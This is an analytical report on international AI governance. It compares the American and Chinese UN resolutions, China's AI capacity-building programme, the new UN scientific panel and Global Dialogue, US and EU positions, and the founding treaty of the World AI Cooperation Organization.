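AI capacity-building has its broadest support in a UN General Assembly resolution that China proposed, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (78/311). The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. On 21 March 2024 it had adopted an American proposal, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (78/265), also without a vote.

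The United States supported the Chinese resolution. China's ambassador thanked Washington for its "positive role" and called the American text "more general", according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The two texts have a lot in common. The first operative paragraph of each resolves to bridge AI divides "between and within countries", and the Chinese resolution reaffirms the American one.

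| Subject | American resolution (78/265) | Chinese resolution (78/311) |
|---|---|---|
| Human rights | States should stop using AI that cannot comply with human rights law | Human rights "must be respected" |
| Safety | Testing before release, incident reporting, security, labels on AI-generated content | A general aim of minimising risks |
| Development | Infrastructure, computing power, technology transfer, research funding | Technology transfer, finance, training courses, joint laboratories, capacity-building centres |
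| Non-discrimination | Finding and reducing bias in data; gender, racial and disability equality | Action against racism and algorithmic bias; removing barriers for women, Indigenous peoples and others |

The Chinese resolution is stronger on rights than any of the four declarations because it contains the phrase "human rights", which appears twice in its operative paragraphs. China evidently accepts this language when it needs the agreement of the whole Assembly. But the resolution doesn't specify what respect for human rights would require. The American text calls on states to "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. It also encourages notice, explanation and human review of automated decisions, which would help someone whose benefits a computer wrongly stopped. The American text mentions privacy several times, while the Chinese resolution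 never mentions it.

The two resolutions differ just as much on safety. Both use the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", but only the American one lists measures to achieve it. The Chinese resolution comes closest to such a measure when it encourages states to consider the risks as well as the benefits of expanding open-source AI.

The Chinese resolution isn't clearly stronger than the American one on development, although one would expect it to be. The American resolution "calls upon" states to assist developing countries, including by "urgently mobilizing" technology and finance. The Chinese one only "encourages" them to increase finance and training, which in UN drafting is weaker than "calls upon". But it is more practical about the form of help, and it asks the secretary-general to report on the problems developing countries face. Neither resolution sets a sum of money, and both call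 for technology transfer on "mutually agreed terms", so a company may still refuse or charge full price.

"Non-discriminatory" also has a commercial meaning in these texts. The American resolution mentions a "non-discriminatory business environment" in a long paragraph on the private sector. The Chinese resolution gives the same phrase its own paragraph, addressed to the whole international community. That paragraph could help China argue against American restrictions on its AI industry, which China's ambassador criticised when the resolution passed.

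### The 2024 plan and the Group of Friends

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, announced the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan at a UN meeting that September, in a speech published as *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide* (Wang, 2024). *AI Within the Cognitive Cage of the "Official" (士)* (2025) reproduces the plan's full English text. The plan sets five goals, covering infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, skills, data and safety, and then lists ten Chinese actions.

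Eight of the ten actions begin with "China is ready to", which is an invitation to talk. They cover joint laboratories, models for farming and health care, language data, and the exchange of methods for testing AI. In the only action with a number and a date, the Chinese government "will hold" 10 workshops and seminars by the end of 2025, mainly for developing countries. This is among the firmest promises in any of the China-led texts because it specifies who will do what by when, although nobody is assigned to check that it is kept.

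In the same speech, Wang proposed a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. At the UN, a "group of friends" is an informal set of countries that promote a shared cause. China's vice foreign minister later announced that China had set up the group, according to Tsinghua University. China and Zambia co-chair the group, which holds seminars and other events. According to Basu, it includes 80 countries and UN entities.

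The group could not have submitted resolution 78/311, although Basu says it did, because Wang proposed the group nearly three months after the Assembly adopted the resolution. Zambia was also an early sponsor of the American resolution, so a country can work with China on this subject without choosing it over the United States.

### What China has delivered

The first workshop took place before Wang announced the plan. China and the UN held it in Shanghai from 3 to 6 September 2024, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *The Workshop on AI Capacity Building Seminar held in Shanghai* (2024). Wang reported that nearly 40 countries took part. The third opened in October 2025 at East China Normal University, with 38 participants from 21 countries. They covered ethics, governance, industry and education, and visited companies and research institutes.

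With two months left in 2025, the series had thus reached three events. China may still have met its target of 10, because the plan also counts "seminars" and doesn't define them. Chinese universities and companies run other courses too. Yao and colleagues report that Tianjin University of Technology and other Chinese institutions helped Colombia train a first group of 125 teachers. Huawei has agreed to train 20,000 young Peruvians.

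Xi made much larger promises in July 2026, according to *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026). He said that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, develop AI application centres with six regional and political groupings, and enable 30 countries to use MAZU, its AI-based weather-warning system.

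| Area | Announced | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops | 10 workshops and seminars by the end of 2025 | Three in the main series by October 2025 |
| Training places | 5,000 between 2026 and 2031 | No figures yet |
| Centres | With ASEAN, the Arab League, the African Union, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS | A BRICS centre in Shanghai and a joint centre with Laos |
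| Weather warnings | MAZU for 30 countries | Installed in seven countries by April 2026, with online services in more than 40 |

The training offer works out at 1,000 places a year. To provide them, China would need to run about 26 workshops a year the size of the one in October 2025, so it will probably rely on bigger or online courses. This would be a large increase for China's programme, but an equal split among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN, would give each only about seven places a year.

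The MAZU promise is harder to judge. China had already passed 30 countries before Xi spoke if "use" includes online services, but it has to add 23 if "use" means a system installed in the country. The BRICS centre also existed before July 2026, so one of the six promised centres may be an expansion of an existing one. The centre with Laos has produced LaoAI, a national language model trained on Lao text, which came out in September 2025.

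There is no reliable total for money spent. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) gives the largest figure, putting Chinese companies' foreign investments and contracts in digital infrastructure since 2017 at more than $22 billion in 106 countries. Most of that period came before the AI texts. The figure isn't a measure of aid, because it includes telephone networks, "smart city" surveillance, and contracts that the recipients may be paying for.

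Like China, others have announced more support for AI capacity-building than they can show. A report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres on funding this work noted "numerous financing announcements" in the previous year but described progress as uneven. An expert body had recommended a global fund that would give every region a minimum level of AI capacity. In July 2026, Guterres said that more than 20 countries, including China, had agreed to contribute to a smaller effort, a UN-supported network for capacity-building.

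### Aid, exports and dependence

Wong and Fedasiuk, who study China at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argue that the programme helps Chinese companies win markets. They start with China's domestic rules. In one standard, TC260, the committee behind China's AI safety framework, tells developers to sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% contain "illegal and negative" information. That category includes political material the Communist Party dislikes.

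If a country buys Chinese data centres, sends its officials to Chinese courses and then copies these rules, Chinese models would already comply. An American company would have to build a special version for that country, suppress some answers or stay out of the market. Wong and Fedasiuk expect more governments to find Chinese-style rules convenient as Chinese sales grow.

Wong and Fedasiuk's argument is weak where it moves from buying Chinese equipment to copying Chinese rules. They cite joint AI standards that China has announced with Laos and Cambodia, and translations of Chinese standards for use in Southeast Asia, but neither shows that a government has adopted TC260's rules on training data. They also concede that China's engagement may have been more symbolic than substantive. But they are right that commerce is part of the programme. The Action Plan's matchmaking events are openly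 commercial, and China's 2024 plan offers closer cooperation on the AI "industry and supply chain".

Recipients can still benefit from a programme that serves the exporter. Basu, who is critical of China's aims, accepts that Chinese technology is often cheaper and easier to deploy than Western alternatives. A team in Uganda used Qwen 3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to build Sunflower, which covers 31 Ugandan languages and supports work in health care, schools and public offices. Singapore, a much richer country, switched the base of its Southeast Asian language model from Meta's Llama to Qwen. According to Yao and colleagues, the Qwen-based model runs on consumer devices, so small firms can use it without a large computing cluster.

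These examples make a stronger case for open models than for the declarations. Alibaba had published its models for anyone to download, so the teams did not need a Chinese government programme to use them.

Downloaded models can carry political bias. Wong and Fedasiuk note that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 and repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan. Removing the basic filters from a local copy doesn't remove the influence of the training data. This bias would be a serious fault in a history tutor but would hardly matter in a tool that identifies crop diseases.

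A country's dependence on a supplier is largely a matter of how hard it is to switch to another. Singapore replaced an American model with a Chinese one and could presumably switch again. Replacing a national cloud system is much harder, because officials would have to move records and software and retrain staff. In Cambodia, the company ByteDC offers government departments and banks a cloud service that runs on Huawei technology. The risk that Wong and Fedasiuk describe is therefore greater for infrastructure than for open models.

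The American programme is more openly commercial. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications that federal agencies can help finance. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said Washington wanted the world to use "the American AI stack", from chips upwards. The government has also announced plans to send "Tech Corps" volunteers abroad to promote American models and help people adopt them, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*.

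The Chinese and American governments both want their companies to sell other countries a full set of technology. China presents its programme as a public good and adds courses for officials, while the United States presents its own as a way to win. The United States has also reduced some of its support for training. Basu reports that in early 2026 the country left the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries build cybersecurity skills.

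Developing countries can adopt parts of either package. Basu finds that they use Chinese products selectively, without endorsing Beijing's wider view of AI governance, and remain open to working with the EU and the United States. A ministry with enough technical staff could run a Chinese open model on American chips, though neither government is promoting that combination.

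## What do they say about sovereignty, the United Nations and technology restrictions?

Under the China-led texts, each state should govern AI under its own laws, countries should agree on global rules mainly through the United Nations, and nobody should use a technological lead or export controls to hold other countries back. The EU and many developing countries also support a role for the UN, often with more emphasis on human rights. The United States rejects global governance of AI, and the restrictions that China objects to are mostly American.

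### Each country's own laws

The 2023 Initiative asks anyone who provides AI to another country to respect that country's sovereignty and "strictly abide by" its laws. The Chinese text, in the file that China (2025) sent to UNCTAD, also asks suppliers to accept the jurisdiction of those laws (接受他国法律管辖), which the English leaves out. This could matter if, for example, a Chinese company followed Kenyan law when designing a chatbot for Kenya but insisted that only Chinese courts could hear complaints about it. The Chinese wording discourages this, so the clause would restrain China's own exporters as well as American ones.

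The Shanghai Declaration encourages countries to write AI laws "based on their own national conditions". The 2025 Action Plan lists respect for national sovereignty among its principles. Point 11 adds respect for "developmental differences", which could let a poorer country adopt lighter rules or introduce rules later.

In July 2026 Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, extended the idea of sovereignty from making laws to buying products. He described digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva*, 2026). This definition suits China, whose companies sell AI abroad while Washington urges governments to buy American AI.

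The American definition of sovereignty is just as convenient. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), a speech given in New Delhi by the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, defines "real AI sovereignty" as owning and using the best technology available, which Kratsios made clear was American. The EU, which depends heavily on American technology, uses the word to mean building its own data centres.

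### From "coercive measures" to "technology barriers"

The Initiative opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. It also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a term Chinese diplomats use for sanctions and export controls. It doesn't name the United States, but the US government had tightened limits on advanced chip exports to China the day before Xi announced the Initiative. The Chinese text is harsher, using the word "maliciously" (恶意) for both the obstruction and the disruption, which the English translation omits.

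| Source | Sovereignty | United Nations | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | "respect other countries' national sovereignty" | Supports UN talks on an institution to govern AI | Opposes "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" |
| 2024 Shanghai Declaration | Laws "based on their own national conditions" | "the main channel" | "avoid technical barriers" |
| 2025 Action Plan | "respecting national sovereignty" | "the main channel" | "reduce and remove technology barriers" |
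| Xi's speech, July 2026 (official summary) | Not mentioned | "important role" | Opposes "overstretching the national security concept" |

The 2024 and 2025 texts use considerably softer language on restrictions. A "technology barrier" could be an export ban, but also a patent or an incompatible standard, and neither text accuses anyone of creating one. Both came from a conference with foreign guests, which may explain the milder tone.

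China's policy had not softened. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, condemned "high fences around a small yard" at the UN Security Council in September 2025. American officials had used a similar phrase to describe their policy of strictly guarding a short list of technologies.

Xi took a tougher line in July 2026 than the 2025 plan had. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he called on countries to oppose "overstretching" national security in AI and "placing one country's security over that of others". Here he criticised the usual justification for export controls without condemning the controls themselves, and his wording leaves room for restrictions that a government considers reasonable. China also restricts exports on national security grounds, and in April 2025 it required licences for exports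 of several rare earths, metals that many high-tech products need.

The American case for chip controls is that the same chips can train a commercial chatbot or a military system, so a seller cannot separate the two uses. The Initiative doesn't answer this argument. It recognises no good reason for one country to withhold AI technology from another, although it also calls for keeping AI away from terrorists and criminals. A government that took that aim seriously might well refuse to export a model that was good at designing weapons. The Action Plan comes closer to acknowledging the problem, because it limits the open flow of technology to "non-sensitive" resources.

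The language on the UN, by contrast, has become weaker. The Shanghai Declaration and the Action Plan call the UN "the main channel" for AI governance, but the official summary of Xi's speech refers only to its "important role". Xi spoke the day after the treaty founding WAICO, which is outside the UN, was signed, so the weaker phrase may have been deliberate. But it probably isn't a settled change, because Jia had used "main channel" in Geneva only eleven days earlier.

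### What the BRICS leaders accepted

A statement by the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, helps show which of these positions other countries share. The leaders adopted it under Brazil's chairmanship at a summit in Rio de Janeiro that ended on 7 July 2025. Malaysia, Bolivia and Cuba, which are partner countries rather than full members, also endorsed it, according to D'Auria.

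The BRICS statement supports all three Chinese positions in some form. It puts the UN at the centre of AI governance and defends every country's right to establish its own regulatory framework. It also calls on countries to avoid "barriers to global AI development and supply chains". Its phrase "the rights and interests of humanity" also appears in the English version of the 2023 Initiative.

The statement doesn't accuse anyone of creating the barriers, and it doesn't mention exclusive groups, ideological lines, technological monopolies or unilateral coercive measures. Russia had repeated China's terms in the two countries' 2024 joint statement, but the leaders of the wider group did not use them here.

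The BRICS leaders also included several things that the four China-led declarations lack:

- The right to make one's own rules comes with "upholding fundamental rights", though the statement doesn't use the phrase "human rights".
- Copyright owners should have protection against unauthorised use of their work by AI, with "fair remuneration".
- Independent audits should check AI systems for bias.
- UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics is an example of the kind of framework countries need.
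- Research on artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, needs a "prudent approach", because a few owners could otherwise make inequality and dependence worse.

China accepted all of this as a member, so its own declarations are a poor guide to the most it will agree to. Its acceptance of UNESCO's language on human rights also suggests this.

The leaders wrote that countries must avoid "fragmentation and duplication" of AI governance "at all costs", and warned that the spread of new initiatives could weaken cooperation among states. This passage is awkward for China, which proposed its own initiative, WAICO, about three weeks later.

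### A panel and a dialogue

The UN now has two bodies devoted to AI governance. In 2024, UN members agreed in principle to create them, and the General Assembly set out how they would work in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. Neither body deals with military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members who serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The UN secretary-general proposes them after an open call for candidates, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel reviews existing research and publishes one main report a year, which should be useful to policymakers but should not prescribe policy.

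The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of one or two days for governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its agenda includes safe AI systems, help for developing countries, human rights, human oversight and open-source AI. The two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary of the meeting. Participants don't negotiate or vote on a declaration.

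The 2025 Action Plan called for the "early operation" of both bodies, and China voted for the panel's members in February 2026. The United States had let the resolution pass in August 2025, but it asked for a recorded vote on the appointments and opposed them. Its representative called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

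The UN approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Among the supporters, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", while the EU and Britain stressed its independence and scientific standards.

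### The first session in Geneva

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 of the UN's 193 members attended, along with more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the report's main findings. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15%, and all other countries together have about 10%. AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. Bengio and Ressa chose not to recommend policies because they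 thought this would politicise the panel's evidence.

Organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. China's emphasis on development is therefore closer to the priorities of governments than to those of the researchers, companies and campaigners who took part.

The ministers described a problem with letting each country make its own rules. In the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript of the second afternoon, Rwanda's minister complained that African businesses struggle to expand when every market has different rules. Thailand's minister called fragmentation the greatest risk to trust in AI. Indonesia's minister sought a middle way in which national rules would work together without being identical, and summed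 up the country's position as "capacity before compliance".

The formal result was the chairs' summary, which lists four areas of "emerging convergence". According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's digital technology office, they are:

- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh it against the risks
- the need for investment to close gaps in computing power, data and skills
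- respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, with particular protection for children
- the need for cooperation, because no government, company or institution can govern AI alone

The summary calls the UN a "distinctive convening platform", which is a much weaker role than China's "main channel". A convening platform is a place to meet, and the term doesn't limit how much of the work the G7, the OECD and others can do.

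Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants were broadly positive about the Geneva session, though some found the exchanges abstract. The second session, in New York in May 2027, could matter more. Before then, the new chairs must consult governments to find a common understanding of the priorities for international AI governance. A UN review of digital cooperation takes place around the same time, and the General Assembly can then decide whether to give the panel and the Dialogue wider powers.

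### Washington's rejection and Brussels's conditions

The Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three days before China's plan. The American plan aims to win what it describes as a race by speeding up innovation, building infrastructure and exporting American AI to allies. It also calls for stronger controls on chip exports, including checks on where the chips end up, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House adopted the Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025).

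The US AI Action Plan accuses international bodies of promoting "burdensome regulations" and codes of conduct that don't match American values. The law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan* points out that the plan still calls for the United States to take an active part in these bodies rather than leave a gap for China to fill.

American officials have since moved further away from these bodies. In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios told other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that bureaucracy slows the adoption of useful technology, that the UN Dialogue maintains "a general atmosphere of fear", and that centralised control in the name of safety makes tyranny more likely. The tyranny argument deserves more attention than it usually gets, because many UN members censor their own citizens, and a global body with real power over AI could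 give them influence over what models everywhere may output.

This objection is much weaker against the existing bodies, because the panel cannot prescribe policy and the Dialogue can only discuss it. Neither could censor a model or delay its release. The United States did send an adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption, growth and liberty. But this was working-level participation in a meeting with more than 60 ministers, well short of the active role that the Action Plan had recommended for countering China.

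The American and Chinese positions on national control are surprisingly close. Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" and promised that the United States would not impose global standards, and a Chinese diplomat could accept both statements. The two governments disagree about whether there should also be global rules, and about which countries may buy which technology. Kratsios praised Trump's repeal of a Biden-era export scheme that had put partners such as India in a second tier. American policy has thus become more open towards friendly countries, while the Action Plan seeks tighter controls on advanced chips.

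The EU supports the UN process but has its own priorities for it. Its Geneva statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), bases the EU's approach on international human rights law and asks for the panel to work "free of any external pressure or influence". It also calls the participation of companies, researchers and civil society essential. The Chinese plan is less clear about who should take part. Its first point welcomes "social organizations", but its final point, on including many kinds of participant, mentions companies, think tanks, researchers and officials and omits campaign groups.

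The EU has moved closer to the United States on supply chains. In June 2026 it joined the American-led Pax Silica, which then had 24 signatories. China could reasonably regard this as the kind of exclusive group that China's Initiative opposes. But membership doesn't have to mean choosing a side. Kazakhstan joined at the same time, and three weeks later its president spoke at the opening of Xi's conference in Shanghai.

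### Who gains from a UN process?

Basu, a researcher at Leiden University, gives the most developed argument for distrusting China's support for the UN. The argument starts in the 1990s, when the United States promoted an internet with open flows of information, in which companies and civil society shared in governance. Beijing disliked this model but could do little except censor the internet at home. Basu argues that China wants to shape the norms for AI early, so that they put state control ahead of individual liberty.

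In Basu's account, Chinese technology exports increase China's material power, while its diplomacy makes state-centred governance look legitimate. Basu expects China to build agreement among friendly countries in WAICO and then take that agreement to the UN, "a body that it increasingly believes it can control".

The texts partly support this argument. The sovereignty clauses protect governments from outside interference but give citizens no protection from their own governments. BRICS also refers to the "leading role of governments" in AI governance. CSIS found that many governments speaking about the new UN bodies stressed sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel, while many Western states wanted independent experts chosen on merit.

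Supporters of a UN role reply that poorer countries have little say elsewhere. In Geneva, the *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) by the South Centre, a policy organisation of developing countries, argued that a handful of large economies cannot decide the governance of AI alone. The minister from the Maldives, which has about half a million people, told the Dialogue that the country had not come "to be a footnote". The Maldives does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the Council of Europe, but its vote in the General Assembly counts as much as that of the United States.

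This advantage is limited. The Dialogue takes no votes, so a small state's influence there depends on sending representatives who can argue its case. The UN relies on voluntary donations to help with these representatives' travel. The Assembly does vote, but it cannot make the United States sell chips or a Chinese company open its models to inspection.

The first results also suggest that China is far from controlling the process. Human rights and human oversight are on the Dialogue's agenda, and the chairs' summary repeats the commitment to human rights. Indonesia's minister in Geneva wanted human rights, privacy and "meaningful human oversight" to remain central to AI governance, although Basu lists Indonesia among the democracies that increasingly control information online. Chad's minister cited UNESCO's recommendation and called ethics the foundation of AI's legitimacy.

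Basu is therefore more convincing about what Beijing wants than about its chances of getting it, and is cautious about those chances. Basu sees the UN Dialogue as an opportunity for developing countries to combine development with individual rights. In May 2026 Basu wrote that these countries had not backed the new institutions China was proposing, but that is now out of date because 29 states signed the WAICO treaty two months later.

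## What does the treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization require?

The treaty requires WAICO members to pay an annual contribution and give a year's notice before leaving. None of its main articles requires a member to test an AI system, restrict its use or report an accident. The treaty mostly sets up an organisation, whereas the Council of Europe's AI convention sets standards for what governments do at home. By November 2026 WAICO had 38 founding states, none of them in the G7 or the EU. The treaty needs three ratifications to take effect, but news reports show only two acceptances, by China and Russia, so it was probably not yet in force at the start of December.

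### Purposes and functions

Russia's foreign ministry has published the text of the agreement. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, goes through its main articles in a blog post. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI with a human-centred approach and make it available to all
- to expand international cooperation and create an open, fair and non-discriminatory environment for developing AI
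- to narrow the AI divide by making AI technologies and services easier to obtain
- to address AI risks collectively and promote "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy" AI

The treaty's wording on safety is closer to the American UN resolution of March 2024 than to China's usual list of qualities, and it leaves out "controllable". Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa were among the first signatories, and they presumably found it easy to agree to wording that the whole UN General Assembly had already accepted.

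Article 3 lists the functions meant to serve these purposes. WAICO is to match supply and demand among its members, help with capacity-building, and align AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. It is also to support joint research and open-source development, promote global AI governance that converges with the UN's work, and cooperate with other international organisations. Most of these functions concern development and trade. This is consistent with the Tsinghua-led study of 15 texts and bodies, which gave WAICO a high score for development before the treaty existed.

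The work on rules and standards could affect safety most. For instance, members might agree on a single method for testing medical chatbots, so that a hospital in Zambia could rely on a test done in Malaysia. But they could also fulfil this function by agreeing on standards unrelated to safety, such as a file format for crop data.

Article 3 also limits WAICO's work to civilian AI. It does not restrict what members do themselves, so a member that builds autonomous weapons does not breach the treaty.

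### What members must do

| Article | Subject | Duty on each member |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Purposes | No specific act |
| 3 | Functions, in civilian AI only | No specific act |
| 5 and 6 | A Council, which takes decisions, and a Secretariat | No specific act |
| 7 | Quorum and voting | No specific act |
| 9 | Finance | To pay the annual contribution that the Council sets |
| 10 | Membership, open to all states | New members need the Council's approval |
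| 15 | Entry into force after three ratifications | None |
| 17 | Withdrawal | To give at least a year's written notice and pay what it owes |

The duty to pay meets most of the five-part test for a firm commitment. It applies to each member, the Council sets the amount, payment is due every year, and the organisation will know who has not paid. The purpose of addressing AI risks "collectively" meets no part of the test, because it doesn't specify who should act, what they should do or by when, and no one is responsible for checking.

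Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a further treaty. The World Health Organization's assembly, for example, can adopt health regulations under its constitution that bind every member that doesn't opt out in time. But Magliveras does not point to a similar clause in the WAICO treaty, and the functions in Article 3 are about aligning and promoting rules. A safety guideline adopted by the Council would therefore probably be advisory, unless members separately agreed to follow it.

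Members are also to settle disputes by consultation, without compulsory arbitration, according to *Интеллектуальное большинство* ("The intellectual majority"), an article in the newspaper Kommersant that is the most detailed critique of the treaty's design (Sytnik, 2026). Sytnik heads a Russian organisation called the Coordination Laboratory and sits on an expert council on BRICS. The lack of arbitration matters less than it would in a trade agreement, because members would have little to take to an arbitrator apart from unpaid contributions.

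A government can leave the organization fairly easily by giving one year's notice, but it would still owe any contributions that had fallen due.

### How many votes carry a decision

Each member has one vote in the Council, which should decide by consensus. If consensus proves impossible "after every effort has been exhausted", a proposal needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting. A quorum is at least two-thirds of all members.

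The smallest number of votes that can carry a decision is thus two-thirds of two-thirds of the membership, rounded up at each step. With 38 members, at least 26 must attend, and 18 votes are enough if all 26 vote. Those 18 are 47% of the membership. In a much larger organisation, the share would approach four-ninths, or 44%.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only the quorum attends | Votes needed if all attend | Votes that can block if all attend |
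|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |

Magliveras gives lower figures, 13 votes for an organisation of 29 and one vote for an organisation of three, apparently by rounding down. But 13 votes out of 20 is 65%, just short of two-thirds, and one out of two is half.

A single vote could still carry a decision if WAICO's Council didn't count abstentions as votes. The UN General Assembly follows this practice, treating members that abstain as not "voting". Under the same rule, if one of two Council members present abstained, the other could decide alone. Abstentions would also lower the threshold in a larger Council. If 26 members attended and eight abstained, 12 of the 18 votes cast would be enough. The Council's rules of procedure will presumably settle how to count abstentions.

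Magliveras's wider concern about a very small WAICO is justified. If the organisation starts work with three members, after a third state joins China and Russia in ratifying, China and Russia would form a quorum by themselves. They could pass any decision, including the financial regulations and the scale of contributions, by two votes to none. States that ratified later would join an organisation with those rules already in place. China has a good reason not to use this power, since it wants the other founders to ratify, and it could invite them to help write the rules before they ratify.

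China's formal power would be much smaller in an organisation of 38. It would have one vote, and any 13 members could block a proposal if all 38 attended. At least 13 African states have signed the treaty, so they could block a proposal on their own if they all ratified, attended and voted together.

### Contributions and donors

The Council will set each member's contribution using a system borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail. The union has ten contribution classes, plus one for its least developed members, and countries in each class pay a fixed number of units. A country in a 20-unit class would pay 20 times as much as one in a one-unit class, whatever the total budget. The WAICO Council may also consider a member's level of development and ability to pay. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose the postal model. One possible reason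 is that it gives governments a ready-made ranking, so they don't have to negotiate one.

Article 9 also allows WAICO to accept outside funding from governments, international organisations, companies, individuals and other entities, provided that the Council approves it and it does not distort or restrict WAICO's purposes or functions. The organisation can also earn "lawful revenue" from joint projects, which presumably means it may charge for services such as training or technical advice.

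### From 29 founders to 38

The first signatories came almost entirely from the developing world and the former Soviet Union. Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries signing up* lists 12 countries in Asia, 10 in Africa, four in Latin America and three in Europe (Belarus, Russia and Serbia).

Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to a Chinese foreign ministry text in EIN Presswire's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives*. They were Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam, which brought the total to 37. By 12 August China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was speaking of 38 founding states, and the figure was still 38 in early November.

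Many governments that supported China's earlier texts have not signed the treaty. The leaders of 53 African countries welcomed the Shanghai Declaration in 2024, but only 13 African countries had signed the treaty by the end of July 2026. China's Group of Friends on capacity-building has 80 members, including some UN entities. Signing a treaty that involves annual payments is a bigger step than welcoming a declaration or joining an informal group, and some governments may need more time.

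BRICS is also divided. Sytnik reports that seven of its 11 members have signed: Brazil, China, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Russia and South Africa. Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not. The BRICS leaders' declaration from their September 2026 meeting in Delhi welcomed the World AI Conference but did not mention WAICO, which China had launched at that conference two months earlier.

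India's absence is the most important. India is the world's most populous country, and it competed with China to represent the Global South by hosting its own AI summit in February 2026. Sytnik thinks India could join if WAICO proves truly multilateral and gives members real influence over decisions. India's membership may come up in 2027, when China chairs BRICS.

Two other Asian governments have kept some distance. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering an invitation when Sytnik wrote.

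No G7 or EU country has joined. Distrust of a body based in China and reluctance to annoy Washington are more likely reasons than existing regulation. Magliveras expects some states never to join because they already have binding rules, such as the EU's AI Act, but nothing in the treaty articles Magliveras describes would conflict with the Act. A European government could pay its contribution, attend meetings and go on enforcing EU law.

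China has also invited the United States to join WAICO. Its ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wrote in the People's Daily shortly before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that China would welcome American membership, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The offer was unlikely to succeed with a government that rejects global governance of AI, but China lost nothing by making it, and it supported China's claim that WAICO is open to everyone.

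### Is the treaty in force?

The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the treaty on 6 November, and Beijing Daily published the decision the same day. Within two weeks, Russian Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin signed a decree accepting the agreement, and Russia's foreign ministry then had to notify the Chinese government, according to the Russian state news channel Vesti.

Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. In either case, after approving the treaty at home, the state must notify the depositary, the government that keeps the treaty's records. China is the depositary for WAICO, so Russia's acceptance counts towards the required three only once China has received the notice.

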